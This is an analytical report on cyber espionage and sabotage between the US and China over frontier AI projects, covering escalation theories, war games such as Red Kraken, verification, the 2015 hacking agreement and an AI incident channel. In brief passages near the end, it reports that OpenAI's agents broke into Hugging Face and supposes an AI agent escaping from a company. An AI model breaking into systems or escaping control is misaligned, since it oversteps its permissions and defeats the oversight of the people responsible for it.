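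According to Healey and Jervis, survey respondents were much more reluctant to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack with the same impact. Kreps and Schneider interpret this as a firebreak, a sharp boundary in people's minds between cyber conflict and physical violence.

Other experiments also found restraint. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a survey of 800 people recruited online. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% preferred minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% wanted to escalate with offensive options. In an accompanying game, players representing Beijing preferred to gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. Jensen told Fifth Domain that players in a later study, who came from the United States, Russia and Israel, used cyber operations to keep a dispute from escalating.

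Schneider described an emerging consensus that cyberattacks are not unusually likely to escalate conflict (Marks, 2019, *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, The Washington Post). But findings based on how the public responds to imagined attacks are limited evidence for this, because the public doesn't decide how a country retaliates and imagining an attack is much less frightening than living through one. The findings could also encourage attacks. Healey and Jervis point out that if Americans will not treat even a deadly cyberattack very seriously, an adversary may wonder why it should not try one.

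The same problem applies to disruption of AI projects. Under the decision rule, a calm response to cyberattacks makes war less likely but makes minor sabotage more attractive.

### Why it is hard to escalate with a cyberattack

Borghard and Lonergan think that restraint also has technical causes. A government that wants to retaliate dramatically may find that its hackers cannot give it what it wants, for four reasons:

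1. **The right operation may not exist.** Because serious attacks take long preparation, a state that starts when a crisis begins may be able to reach only minor targets. Access also expires. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last 6 months", whereas a guided bomb may remain useful for a decade.
2. **The effects are uncertain and often small.** A victim can sometimes make itself invulnerable to an attack within minutes by installing an update.
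3. **Attacking has drawbacks for the attacker.** It may reveal secret methods or end the access that spies were using.
4. **Military retaliation seems excessive.** If the original cyberattack did limited harm, bombing the attacker is hard to justify.

Valeriano and Jensen's data fit this argument fairly well, since degradation was rare and responses were mostly mild. AI could weaken the first reason by helping hackers prepare new operations during a crisis. It could also strengthen the second by helping defenders close the gaps more quickly. Borghard and Lonergan add that technical limits cannot fully explain what governments do, because leaders' decisions also depend on the interests at stake and their own attitudes to risk.

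The limits of cyberattacks prevent escalation only when the attacking government can tolerate failure, and they could even make a frightened government more dangerous. Suppose officials believe that a rival will have a decisive capability within three months, but their hackers can delay it by only a week. They might give up, but they might also consider missile strikes or threaten something the rival values more.

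### Three explanations for restraint

**Cyber persistence theory**, developed by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, holds that connected states are in constant contact. A state cannot avoid the contest by refraining from hacking, so each must keep acting to protect its interests and frustrate its rivals. Through repeated operations, they learn what the others will tolerate. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", in which both sides tacitly understand the limits and share an interest in avoiding war.

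For example, the United States might only complain when Chinese hackers copy researchers' emails, but shut down their networks when they stop a training run. After several such cases, Chinese officials could infer where the boundary lay without anyone announcing it. US Cyber Command adopted a version of the theory in 2018, when it began routinely disrupting adversaries instead of waiting for serious attacks, a policy it calls persistent engagement. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) notes that supporters of this policy still rely on conventional deterrence against operations comparable to an armed attack.

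This kind of learning requires each side to understand what the other's operations mean. Schneider's slides report no evidence from war games that cyber operations work as signals, partly because it is hard to connect an action with its effect. If American officials mistake Chinese sabotage for a software bug, China might take their silence as permission.

**The intelligence-contest view**, associated with the political scientist Joshua Rovner, holds that cyber competition is mostly a struggle between intelligence services. Spies have long broken other countries' laws without starting wars, and governments expect some of this from their rivals. On this view, the best measure of an operation is what it contributes to that struggle, such as useful information, rather than military victory. Rovner includes sabotage in the contest because intelligence services carry it out as well as collect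 secrets, but a service that values its access has a reason to use sabotage sparingly.

**The stability-instability paradox** comes from political scientist Glenn Snyder's work on nuclear weapons. If two states are each certain that nuclear war would destroy them both, neither is likely to start one. This stability can make smaller conflicts safer to start, since each side expects the other to stop short of nuclear war. India and Pakistan fought a limited war at Kargil in 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons. Applied to cyberspace, the paradox suggests that the United States and China can disrupt each other's networks because neither expects the other to risk a major war over it.

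All three explanations predict constant spying, but they differ on disruption. The predictions below partly extend the theories to a case they were not designed for.

| Explanation | Espionage | Disruption | When restraint would weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber persistence theory | Constant | Frequent, within limits that rivals learn | If rivals reject or misunderstand the limits |
| Intelligence-contest view | Constant and largely tolerated | Occasional and usually covert | If leaders treat hacking as a military contest |
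| Stability-instability paradox | Constant | Frequent, if leaders think major war is unlikely | If a state doubts that its nuclear forces can survive |

The public record on AI contains plenty of suspected spying but no proven sabotage of a frontier project, which fits the intelligence-contest view best. Secrecy could hide enough sabotage to fit the other two explanations, and all three may also be true together. Intelligence services might run most operations, learn each other's limits through experience, and remain cautious because their governments fear nuclear war.

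The stability-instability paradox would be the least reassuring explanation for restraint in a race for a decisive capability, because it depends on both states remaining able to destroy each other, and such a capability might change that. If Fearon is right that AI is unlikely to make a reliable first strike possible, the restraint should survive. But a government that believed otherwise might stop treating its rival's AI project as a minor matter.

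### When cyber operations stop relieving pressure

Healey and Jervis accept that cyber operations have usually made crises less dangerous. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off airstrikes at the last minute because they might have killed about 150 people. He allowed a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. Healey and Jervis call this use of cyberattacks a pressure release because it lets a leader respond without killing anyone.

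This mechanism means that any serious dispute may lead to cyberattacks, which supports the prediction of continual low-level conflict. But the attacks may have little to do with AI, even if AI companies are among the targets.

Healey and Jervis then argue that the pressure release depends on circumstances, and they describe three ways in which cyber operations could become dangerous.

**Cyber conflict could cause a crisis.** States have become more aggressive as they depend more on computers, and one of them could eventually go too far. American military cyber organisations grew from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 by 2011, and US Cyber Command had 6,200 in its operational units alone by 2018. That growth could simply reflect there being more computers to attack and defend, so Healey and Jervis also point to attackers taking greater risks with old techniques. In 2008, hackers broke into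 the presidential campaigns of Barack Obama and John McCain and only collected information. In 2016, Russia used a similar intrusion but released the stolen emails to influence the election.

That election also shows how states can misunderstand who started an exchange. According to American intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin interfered partly because he believed the United States was behind the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records. American hackers later disrupted a Russian organisation that spread propaganda online. Each government could regard its own action as a response to the other's.

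**A crisis that didn't begin with a cyberattack could still lead to bolder ones.** If the United States and China were close to war over Taiwan, they might use cyber capabilities they had kept in reserve, and the victim might feel less need to limit its response. The reluctance Borghard and Lonergan describe would matter less, because officials facing a war care less about losing a source of intelligence.

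**The prospect of cyberattacks could make a crisis worse.** Healey and Jervis call this the escalation inversion, because the features that make cyberattacks relatively safe in quiet times make them tempting in a crisis. An attack that kills no one may seem an easy way to start a conflict. An attacker that could lose its access to a target's systems after the next software update may use it while it still can. James Miller, formerly the third-ranking official at the Pentagon, told them that the incentives to start a military conflict with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous".

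Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine partly tested these fears. Two weeks into the war, Healey (2022) warned in *Preventing Cyber Escalation in Ukraine and After* that cyber conflict between Russia and the West might also escalate to war. More than three years later, Hurel and Mott reported that the West still faced persistent low-level attacks, particularly from Russia and China, but had not suffered a catastrophic nationwide cyberattack. This is some evidence that restraint can survive a severe crisis. But Russia and NATO both had strong reasons to avoid fighting each other directly, so they may not have reached the conditions that worry Healey and Jervis.

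Healey and Snyder (2026), in the Lawfare article *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, also doubt that past stability will last. They compare a stable system to a thermostat, which pushes the temperature back when it moves too far, and see nothing like this in cyberspace. The apparent stability may instead have come from the general absence of war between great powers. If relations between those powers worsen, there may be no separate restraint on cyber conflict.

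They also think that persistent engagement has not produced the promised results. If the policy had stabilised cyberspace, the number or severity of state attacks should have fallen, but they see no obvious fall in eight years. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the policy stabilises cyberspace, although nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without it. It is weaker evidence against the underlying description of cyberspace as a place of constant contact, because a steady stream of attacks would fit that description.

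One problem is that the departments of a large government can act separately. Healey and Snyder imagine the US military declining to retaliate against Chinese spying that it considers normal, while other departments indict or sanction the spies. Meanwhile, more American hackers enter Chinese infrastructure to prepare for war. Chinese officials would struggle to tell which of these actions showed what the United States would really tolerate. They might even see embarrassing American news stories about China's leaders as part of the same campaign.

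Healey and Snyder expect limits to be especially fragile between rivals who want dominance, because a state that would lose a great deal under its rival's dominance has reason to take more risks before giving way. They quote the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber saying that the United States "must dominate the cyber domain". Americans attribute similar aims to China. CSIS's *Red Kraken* treats a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping, which presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order, as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. That may overstate what Xi meant, but it shows how easily a state can interpret its rival's ambition to lead as a bid for dominance.

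### Would attacks on AI projects be different?

Governments may respond with less restraint to an attack on a frontier AI project than they have to past cyberattacks, because they may value the project far more than most earlier targets. Officials who think that losing the race means permanent domination by a rival may not regard a sabotaged training run as ordinary spying. Past cyberattacks provide little evidence about how such officials would respond, because few states can have believed that a cyberattack threatened their survival.

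Governments may also think they have little time if they expect a breakthrough in AI. A government with access to a rival's laboratory cannot count on regaining that access before the breakthrough if it is cut off, so it faces the use-or-lose choice that Healey and Jervis describe. A victim of sabotage might also feel rushed if it feared a larger attack would follow. Borghard and Lonergan think the slow preparation of cyberattacks gives governments more time in a crisis, but an imminent breakthrough could take some of that time away.

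Kreps, who co-wrote the power-plant survey, argues in her chapter of the collection by her and her colleagues that much of the danger comes before AGI arrives, because a long period of uncertainty increases the risk of miscalculation. Faster development could therefore make relations more stable. A shorter race would leave less time to make mistakes, but also less time to discover and correct them. Whether it is safer depends on how much governments can learn about each other's intentions as the technology develops.

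An attack on an AI project might also affect systems its planners did not intend to threaten. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* describes how a nuclear-armed state could mistake espionage for a cyberattack on its nuclear deterrent, or how malware could spread by accident from other systems to nuclear-related ones. An ordinary lab training a language model should have no connection to nuclear weapons. The risk would be greater if the same computers or software also supported military warning systems, because officials might not know at first whether the attacker was targeting the AI project or the warning systems.

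There are also good reasons to expect restraint. Most ways of delaying an AI project kill nobody, and the company can often recover within days or weeks. The firebreak that Kreps and Schneider found should therefore apply at least as strongly here as to an attack on a power plant. A company might also keep the incident secret, which would give its government more freedom to respond quietly. Healey and Jervis think leaders may have little choice but to respond forcefully once the public learns of a major attack.

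The United States and China could also still destroy each other with nuclear weapons. A one-week delay in a training run seems far too small a loss for either to risk nuclear war over. If they disrupted AI projects for commercial advantage, they would have particular reason to limit the damage, since they would lose more in a war than they could hope to gain from the disruption.

There is much more reason to expect escalation if officials believe that a decisive capability is near and that cyber sabotage has failed to stop it. MAIM's proponents describe a sequence that begins with espionage and covert sabotage but could end with physical attacks. Conflict might stay at a low level for years, then quickly become dangerous after officials change their beliefs about AI. A long calm period would offer limited reassurance, because it would mostly show how governments behave when they don't think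 an emergency has begun.

### Games about AI and cyber conflict

No state has faced this emergency, so researchers use games to explore it. Games can reveal options and misunderstandings that planners overlooked, but they cannot show how likely a real government is to choose an option, because the players do not face the consequences and the designers decide what the players can do.

CSIS, a think tank in Washington, ran a game called Red Kraken in July 2026. Members of two congressional committees played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The scenario began during a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, including ports, railways and the AI tools used in logistics. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on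 it than its opponent.

In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. It then added attacks on logistics software and the technology companies serving the ports. In the final move, it attacked AI-enabled logistics tools that the Americans had left undefended, including the data used to schedule cargo. CSIS concluded that China could use selective disruption to gain time in a crisis while leaving its intentions ambiguous.

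The game illustrates how a few days' delay could be valuable even if the victim fully recovers, and why a broad defence may leave gaps for an opponent that can move its attacks. But the agent had learned from past Chinese operations, which outsiders know about only when someone detects them, and a single game cannot show how often its approach would succeed. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University's NSI Cyber and Tech Center, notes that researchers have studied AI far less as a simulated adversary than as a tool for decision-makers.

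Red Kraken also gives little evidence about escalation. In CSIS's description, the American team spends all three moves defending, so the game does not test whether the team would have retaliated. The attacks also supported a military campaign over Taiwan rather than a race to build AI.

Intelligence Rising deals with the race more directly. Players usually form four teams representing governments and technology companies, and a game lasts about four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of three people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

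The facilitators recalled widespread cyberwarfare in their games, especially for espionage. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Players often formed blocs along national lines, and the losing side in a race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying "radically transformative AI". The facilitators became more worried about a direct war over AI as they ran more games.

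This pattern supports the distinction between routine spying and a crisis near the end of a race, but it is less clear how well it reflects the real world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues relied on facilitators' memories, and the designers intended the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players also know that the session will end in a few hours, so they have much less to fear from launching missiles near the end than a president would. As in the repeated game described earlier, restraint is harder to sustain when few rounds remain in which to punish an attack.

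In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, from the same series as Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues report that participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought remained. In Robot Insurgency, it had depended on who they thought was responsible. Misjudging either the culprit or the time left could therefore push a government towards force.

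*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a larger study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used a war game with 580 players to test how cyber operations might affect nuclear decisions. It compared three possibilities: that uncertainty about technology leads to pre-emptive attacks, that it leads to restraint, and that confidence in a technology encourages aggressive attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. Fear of their own cyber vulnerabilities did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident in their ability to hack the other side.

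That finding suggests that overconfidence can sometimes be more dangerous than uncertainty. A government unsure whether its hackers could disable a rival's AI project might hesitate, while one that felt certain of success might attack and then have to decide what to do when the operation failed.

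## Measures that could reduce the conflict

States could make cyber conflict over AI rarer or less dangerous by protecting their projects, letting rivals check them, agreeing on limits, talking during incidents, or threatening to retaliate. There is no public record of how well any of these measures works against sabotage of a frontier AI project, so the evidence comes mostly from nuclear arms control, commercial hacking and war.

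### Making sabotage less useful

A resilient system keeps working after an attack or recovers quickly, which leaves the attacker with less to gain. Ukraine offers some evidence of this. Its laws kept government data out of the public cloud until a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when parliament changed them and ministries began moving data abroad. In June 2022, Microsoft reported that the government had kept operating even though an early Russian missile strike had hit a government data centre. Microsoft provided some of the cloud services, so it had an interest in reporting that they worked, but the basic point is hard to dispute. An AI company can similarly copy a model to another site, though a spare data centre would be far more expensive.

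*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the race takes. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It recommends making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals might gain from AI.

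These two recommendations would influence different governments. If American laboratories could recover quickly from sabotage, China would have less reason to attempt it. If the United States could counter Chinese AI weapons, it would have less to fear from falling behind, and so less reason to sabotage China.

In the decision rule's first example, the threshold would rise from 1.7% to 8.5% if sabotage removed 2% of the danger instead of 10%. Cutting the feared loss from 1,000 units to 200 would have the same effect, and making both changes would raise the threshold to 42.5%. Unlike reassurance about intentions, resilience also reduces the ordinary competitive gain from delaying a rival.

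Mazarr proposes a broader strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its whole society, including power grids and disaster services, more resilient. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM relies on the constant threat of striking first.

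Parts of Mazarr's proposal conflict with each other. Better intelligence probably means more hacking, which the other side may mistake for preparation to attack, and continued investment may look like racing. Mazarr accepts that a promise of restraint alone would not be enough because the two countries trust each other too little. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller adds that reputations change slowly, and that foreign governments will believe a state's actions over its words when they differ.

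Mueller also notes that owners have to pay for most protection in advance, and that an attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected. Private companies may resist the expense, but Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that firms and countries prepared for recurring AI accidents could eventually do better than those that won the initial sprint.

Protection is also a poor way to deter attackers who lose almost nothing by trying. As Mueller notes, they have little reason to stop, even if they will almost certainly fail. Resilience should therefore reduce successful disruption much more than it reduces probing.

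#### When protection looks suspicious

Mazarr's list of protective measures includes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. This could backfire, because a rival might ask why a purely commercial project needed to hide. How much suspicion a measure raises depends on how unusual it would be for such a project.

Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 5% chance that a project is a bid for dominance. A project seeking dominance would move underground 60% of the time and a commercial one only 10%, so a move underground should raise the estimate to 24%. Nearly every project keeps good backups, say 95% of those seeking dominance and 90% of commercial ones, so better backups should raise it only to 5.3%. The results below assume that sabotage removes 10% of the danger without either measure and 2% with either one.

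| Protection | Rival's estimate of a bid for dominance | Sabotage pays above | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 5% | 1.7% | Yes |
| Moving underground | 24% | 8.5% | Yes |
| Better backups | 5.3% | 8.5% | No |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest states should start with protections that any sensible company would want, such as backups, patched software and spare cooling equipment. Concealment might still be worthwhile if it made sabotage nearly impossible. The most dangerous period would be during construction, when a rival could see the tunnels and still reach the computers.

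### Checking facilities without exposing secrets

Verification means giving a rival evidence that it can check for itself. Nuclear arms control shows how this can work without revealing everything. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a case from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but the two carried different warheads. Inspectors measured the neutrons the warheads gave off to tell the missiles apart without opening them.

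Inspectors at a company's data centre could count the chips, record their serial numbers, measure their electricity use, and check how they are connected, all without reading the company's code. From this they could work out the maximum computing power the company could devote to one model, though they would also learn something about its capacity and plans.

Checking what the chips have been used for is harder. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the record matched the fingerprints. This could show them how large the run was and whether it broke certain agreed rules, while the company kept its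 model and data confidential.

Several parts of this are unproven. The chips' recording system would have to withstand tampering by a state that owned the chips and could take them apart. The test would have to catch any false record the company invented. Both governments would have to trust the computers used for checking, though each suspects the other of hiding flaws in hardware. Even a perfect system would not cover chips that inspectors did not know about.

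Unregistered chips are a realistic concern. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites a case in Singapore in which prosecutors accused three men of lying about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. It also cites a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. An inspector counting chips in China would miss any that Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

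Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible between adversaries. They observe that one model can draft a legal document, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day with no change visible to an inspector. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. They also object that China would cheat while American courts forced American companies to comply, as they believe happened with Soviet arms control. They recommend denying China the technology instead.

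The point about uses is strong, but some checks would still be worthwhile. A government that feared a secret training run would learn something important by confirming that none was under way. Denying China the best chips also has a drawback for low-level conflict, because it would give China more reason to steal technology and to fear an American lead.

Even if inspectors verified a laboratory's hardware, its intentions would remain uncertain, because the laboratory could use the same model for several purposes and change its plans after they left. Closer inspection would reveal more, but Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it might also expose proprietary algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Inspectors who learned how a data centre worked could help hackers disrupt it.

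Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to separate. To make the uses easier to tell apart, they suggest that a group of leading states and companies, which they call an AI cartel, require military AI systems to carry recognisable markers or use separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to valuable markets. These measures could help a rival tell a military drone from a delivery drone, but they would help much less with a general-purpose model still in training, which may have no particular use yet.

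Fujimoto and Benz note that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, a physical test that experts on both sides would accept. They suggest that confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than binding limits, may be more realistic for now. For example, two governments could announce large training runs in advance. A state could still lie, but the announcements would give a state with nothing to hide a simple way to prevent some false alarms.

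### What happened after the 2015 agreement

The closest precedent for an agreed limit on hacking between the United States and China is the commitment Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in September 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft through hacking of trade secrets or other confidential business information to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, and set up a hotline for problems with those requests.

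The agreement did not prohibit states from stealing military plans, diplomatic messages or, for national security purposes, company secrets. It also provided for no inspectors or automatic penalties.

In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 262 compromises by 72 groups that it suspected were based in China or served Chinese interests. Compromises fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. However, FireEye dated the start of the decline to around mid-2014, more than a year before the 2015 US-China agreement, so the agreement can't have started it.

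The decline in the intrusions FireEye counted has several other possible explanations. Mandiant had publicly identified a hacking unit of the Chinese army in 2013, and American prosecutors charged five of its officers in May 2014. Xi was reorganising the army and attacking corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to do private work. The United States was also threatening sanctions. Some of the hacking may have continued unseen, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it found. As China's civilian intelligence service took over more of the work from the army, the hackers may have become fewer but more skilled.

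These explanations are compatible. Xi may have found the promise easy to make because he already wanted tighter control over his hackers, and American pressure may have influenced when he made it. The agreement could then have helped sustain a decline that had started for other reasons. Nobody can say how much the agreement contributed without knowing what Chinese hackers would have done in its absence.

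China's compliance was questionable from the beginning. Within a month, CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that suspected Chinese hackers had tried to enter the networks of seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies since the agreement. It had blocked the attempts, and it inferred from the choice of targets that the hackers wanted commercial secrets. In November 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month, American prosecutors charged two men with a long campaign of theft from technology companies and their customers, and linked the men to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

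The hacking resumed during a trade war. Once relations had deteriorated, Xi would have expected less benefit from keeping the promise and perhaps less harm from breaking it. This case fits well with Mueller's advice that rewards work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves. The 2015 agreement still suggests that rivals can sometimes restrain a particular kind of hacking for a time, even without formal inspection.

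Copying the agreement's wording would not protect AI companies very well. Whether a theft broke the agreement depended on the purpose of the theft. A frontier model is valuable to both companies and armies, so a government that stole one could always say it was assessing a threat.

### Banning disruption or banning spying

Violations of a ban on disrupting AI facilities would be easier to detect than violations of a ban on spying on them. When a training run fails, the company knows that something has gone wrong and can look for the cause, though it may never rule out an ordinary bug. A spy who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may have no reason to investigate.

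Governments would also be more likely to comply with a ban on disruption than with a ban on espionage. The United States and China rely on espionage, and a state that gave it up would know less about whether its rival was cheating. Disruption may matter less to them. Mueller suggests that China might choose to follow closely behind American AI developers and use their discoveries. It would then want to steal American research, but sabotaging it would be counterproductive.

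Enforcement would still be difficult because the victim would have to show that the failure was deliberate, identify the attacker, and perhaps reveal how it knew.

The larger weakness of a ban on disruption is that rivals could keep the access they would need to break it. In July 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed in a United Nations report that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure through hacking. The norm is voluntary and covers only damage, not access. According to American officials, Chinese hackers have since spent years inside American infrastructure without disrupting it.

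A stricter ban could forbid entry to systems that control cooling, power and safety equipment, whatever the intruder did there. These systems hold few secrets worth stealing, so the rule would prohibit little useful espionage. Investigators who found an intruder there wouldn't have to guess at the intruder's purpose. The same rule would work badly for the computers that train the model, since a spy who wants to steal the model and a saboteur who wants to corrupt it both need access to them.

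A ban on disruption would therefore be the better starting point, particularly if it covered access to control systems. But it would mainly help states that would rather not sabotage each other. A government convinced that its rival was about to gain a decisive capability would probably break the ban.

### The AI incident channel and dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the White House announced a US-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. The Chinese statement called the technology "AI", although the White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments expected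 another exchange by November.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a direct channel between the United States and China would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. The governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

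Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. China's state news agency described the discussion more generally, saying Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when the countries would negotiate them. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting.

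Nobody has publicly reported using the channel in an emergency, so the best evidence of how it might work comes from older hotlines. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. The Soviet Union might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. A warning that an AI agent had escaped from an American company could prevent a similar misunderstanding, especially if it arrived before the victim discovered the intrusion.

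A crisis channel helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who had already used the channel for minor incidents would know whom to call and have some experience of whether the other side's explanations were true.

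A government also has to know what happened before it can warn anyone. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a direct channel between governments would not have shortened that delay.

Gaps in American law make this problem worse. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, points out that no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed in September sets no reporting deadlines. The main American agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides responsibility among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. The channel may therefore need mandatory reporting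 within each country to work well.

The channel is much better suited to accidents than to deliberate sabotage, since a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to admit it. The channel could still help an innocent government deny responsibility quickly.

Cooperation on AI risks does not remove the reasons for rivalry. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen meeting came days after the United States tightened restrictions on technology for China, and that Beijing was threatening countermeasures. The governments were promising this cooperation while each tried to deny the other important materials or equipment.

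### Whether to threaten stronger retaliation

Stronger threats of retaliation could deter some attacks, because under the decision rule an attacker that expects to lose more from retaliation needs a better reason to attack. The events before the 2015 agreement partly support this. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions over malicious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets, and by the end of August newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington in September, and the agreement followed within weeks. The timing suggests that the threat mattered, although Xi also wanted a successful state visit.

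The threat of sanctions had several advantages. Sanctions were a believable response to commercial theft, and the United States could offer to withhold them if China agreed to stop. It could also impose them without hacking anyone.

Retaliating in kind may not deter a state that is behind. Mueller and his co-authors made this point with a comparison to chess, where the weaker side may be happy to lose a rook if it can take a queen. If an American laboratory leads by six months, China might accept a six-month delay to its own less advanced laboratory in exchange for setting the American one back by the same amount.

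To retaliate through cyberspace, a state must break into its rival's systems in advance, and these break-ins can alarm the rival. Economic penalties require no break-ins, though chip restrictions can increase a rival's fear of falling behind.

Each side may also treat the other's punishment as a new attack. If every operation, including a reply, has the same chance r of provoking a reply, one opening attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) operations, including itself. If a third of operations provoke a reply, close to the rate of known cyber responses in Valeriano and Jensen's data, the average is 1.5. If both states adopt tougher policies and reply 80% of the time, the average is 5. Tougher retaliation would have to prevent more than 70% of opening attacks to reduce the total number of operations.

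The threat of retaliation might reduce the conflict if attackers were confident that they would be caught, but the evidence of who carried out an attack is often too weak for that. Baliga and colleagues advise retaliating strongly only when the origin of an attack is clear.

Better attribution usually makes a threat of retaliation more effective without making it harsher. In the first example, doubling the chance of identification from 30% to 60% would raise the threshold for sabotage from 1.7% to 2.9%. If the loss from retaliation were 20 units instead of 4, the same doubling would raise the threshold from 6.5% to 12.5%. Mueller considers the ability to identify attackers clearly desirable because it doesn't threaten anyone who has not attacked. In Baliga and colleagues' model, though, better attribution can weaken deterrence.

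A government could respond to unexplained failures with repairs and investigation, and save sanctions or counter-operations for sabotage it could prove. Some sabotage would go unpunished, particularly if it was subtle. The government would need resilient systems to limit the damage from those attacks, because threats of retaliation are unlikely to deter a state that is confident it will never be identified.
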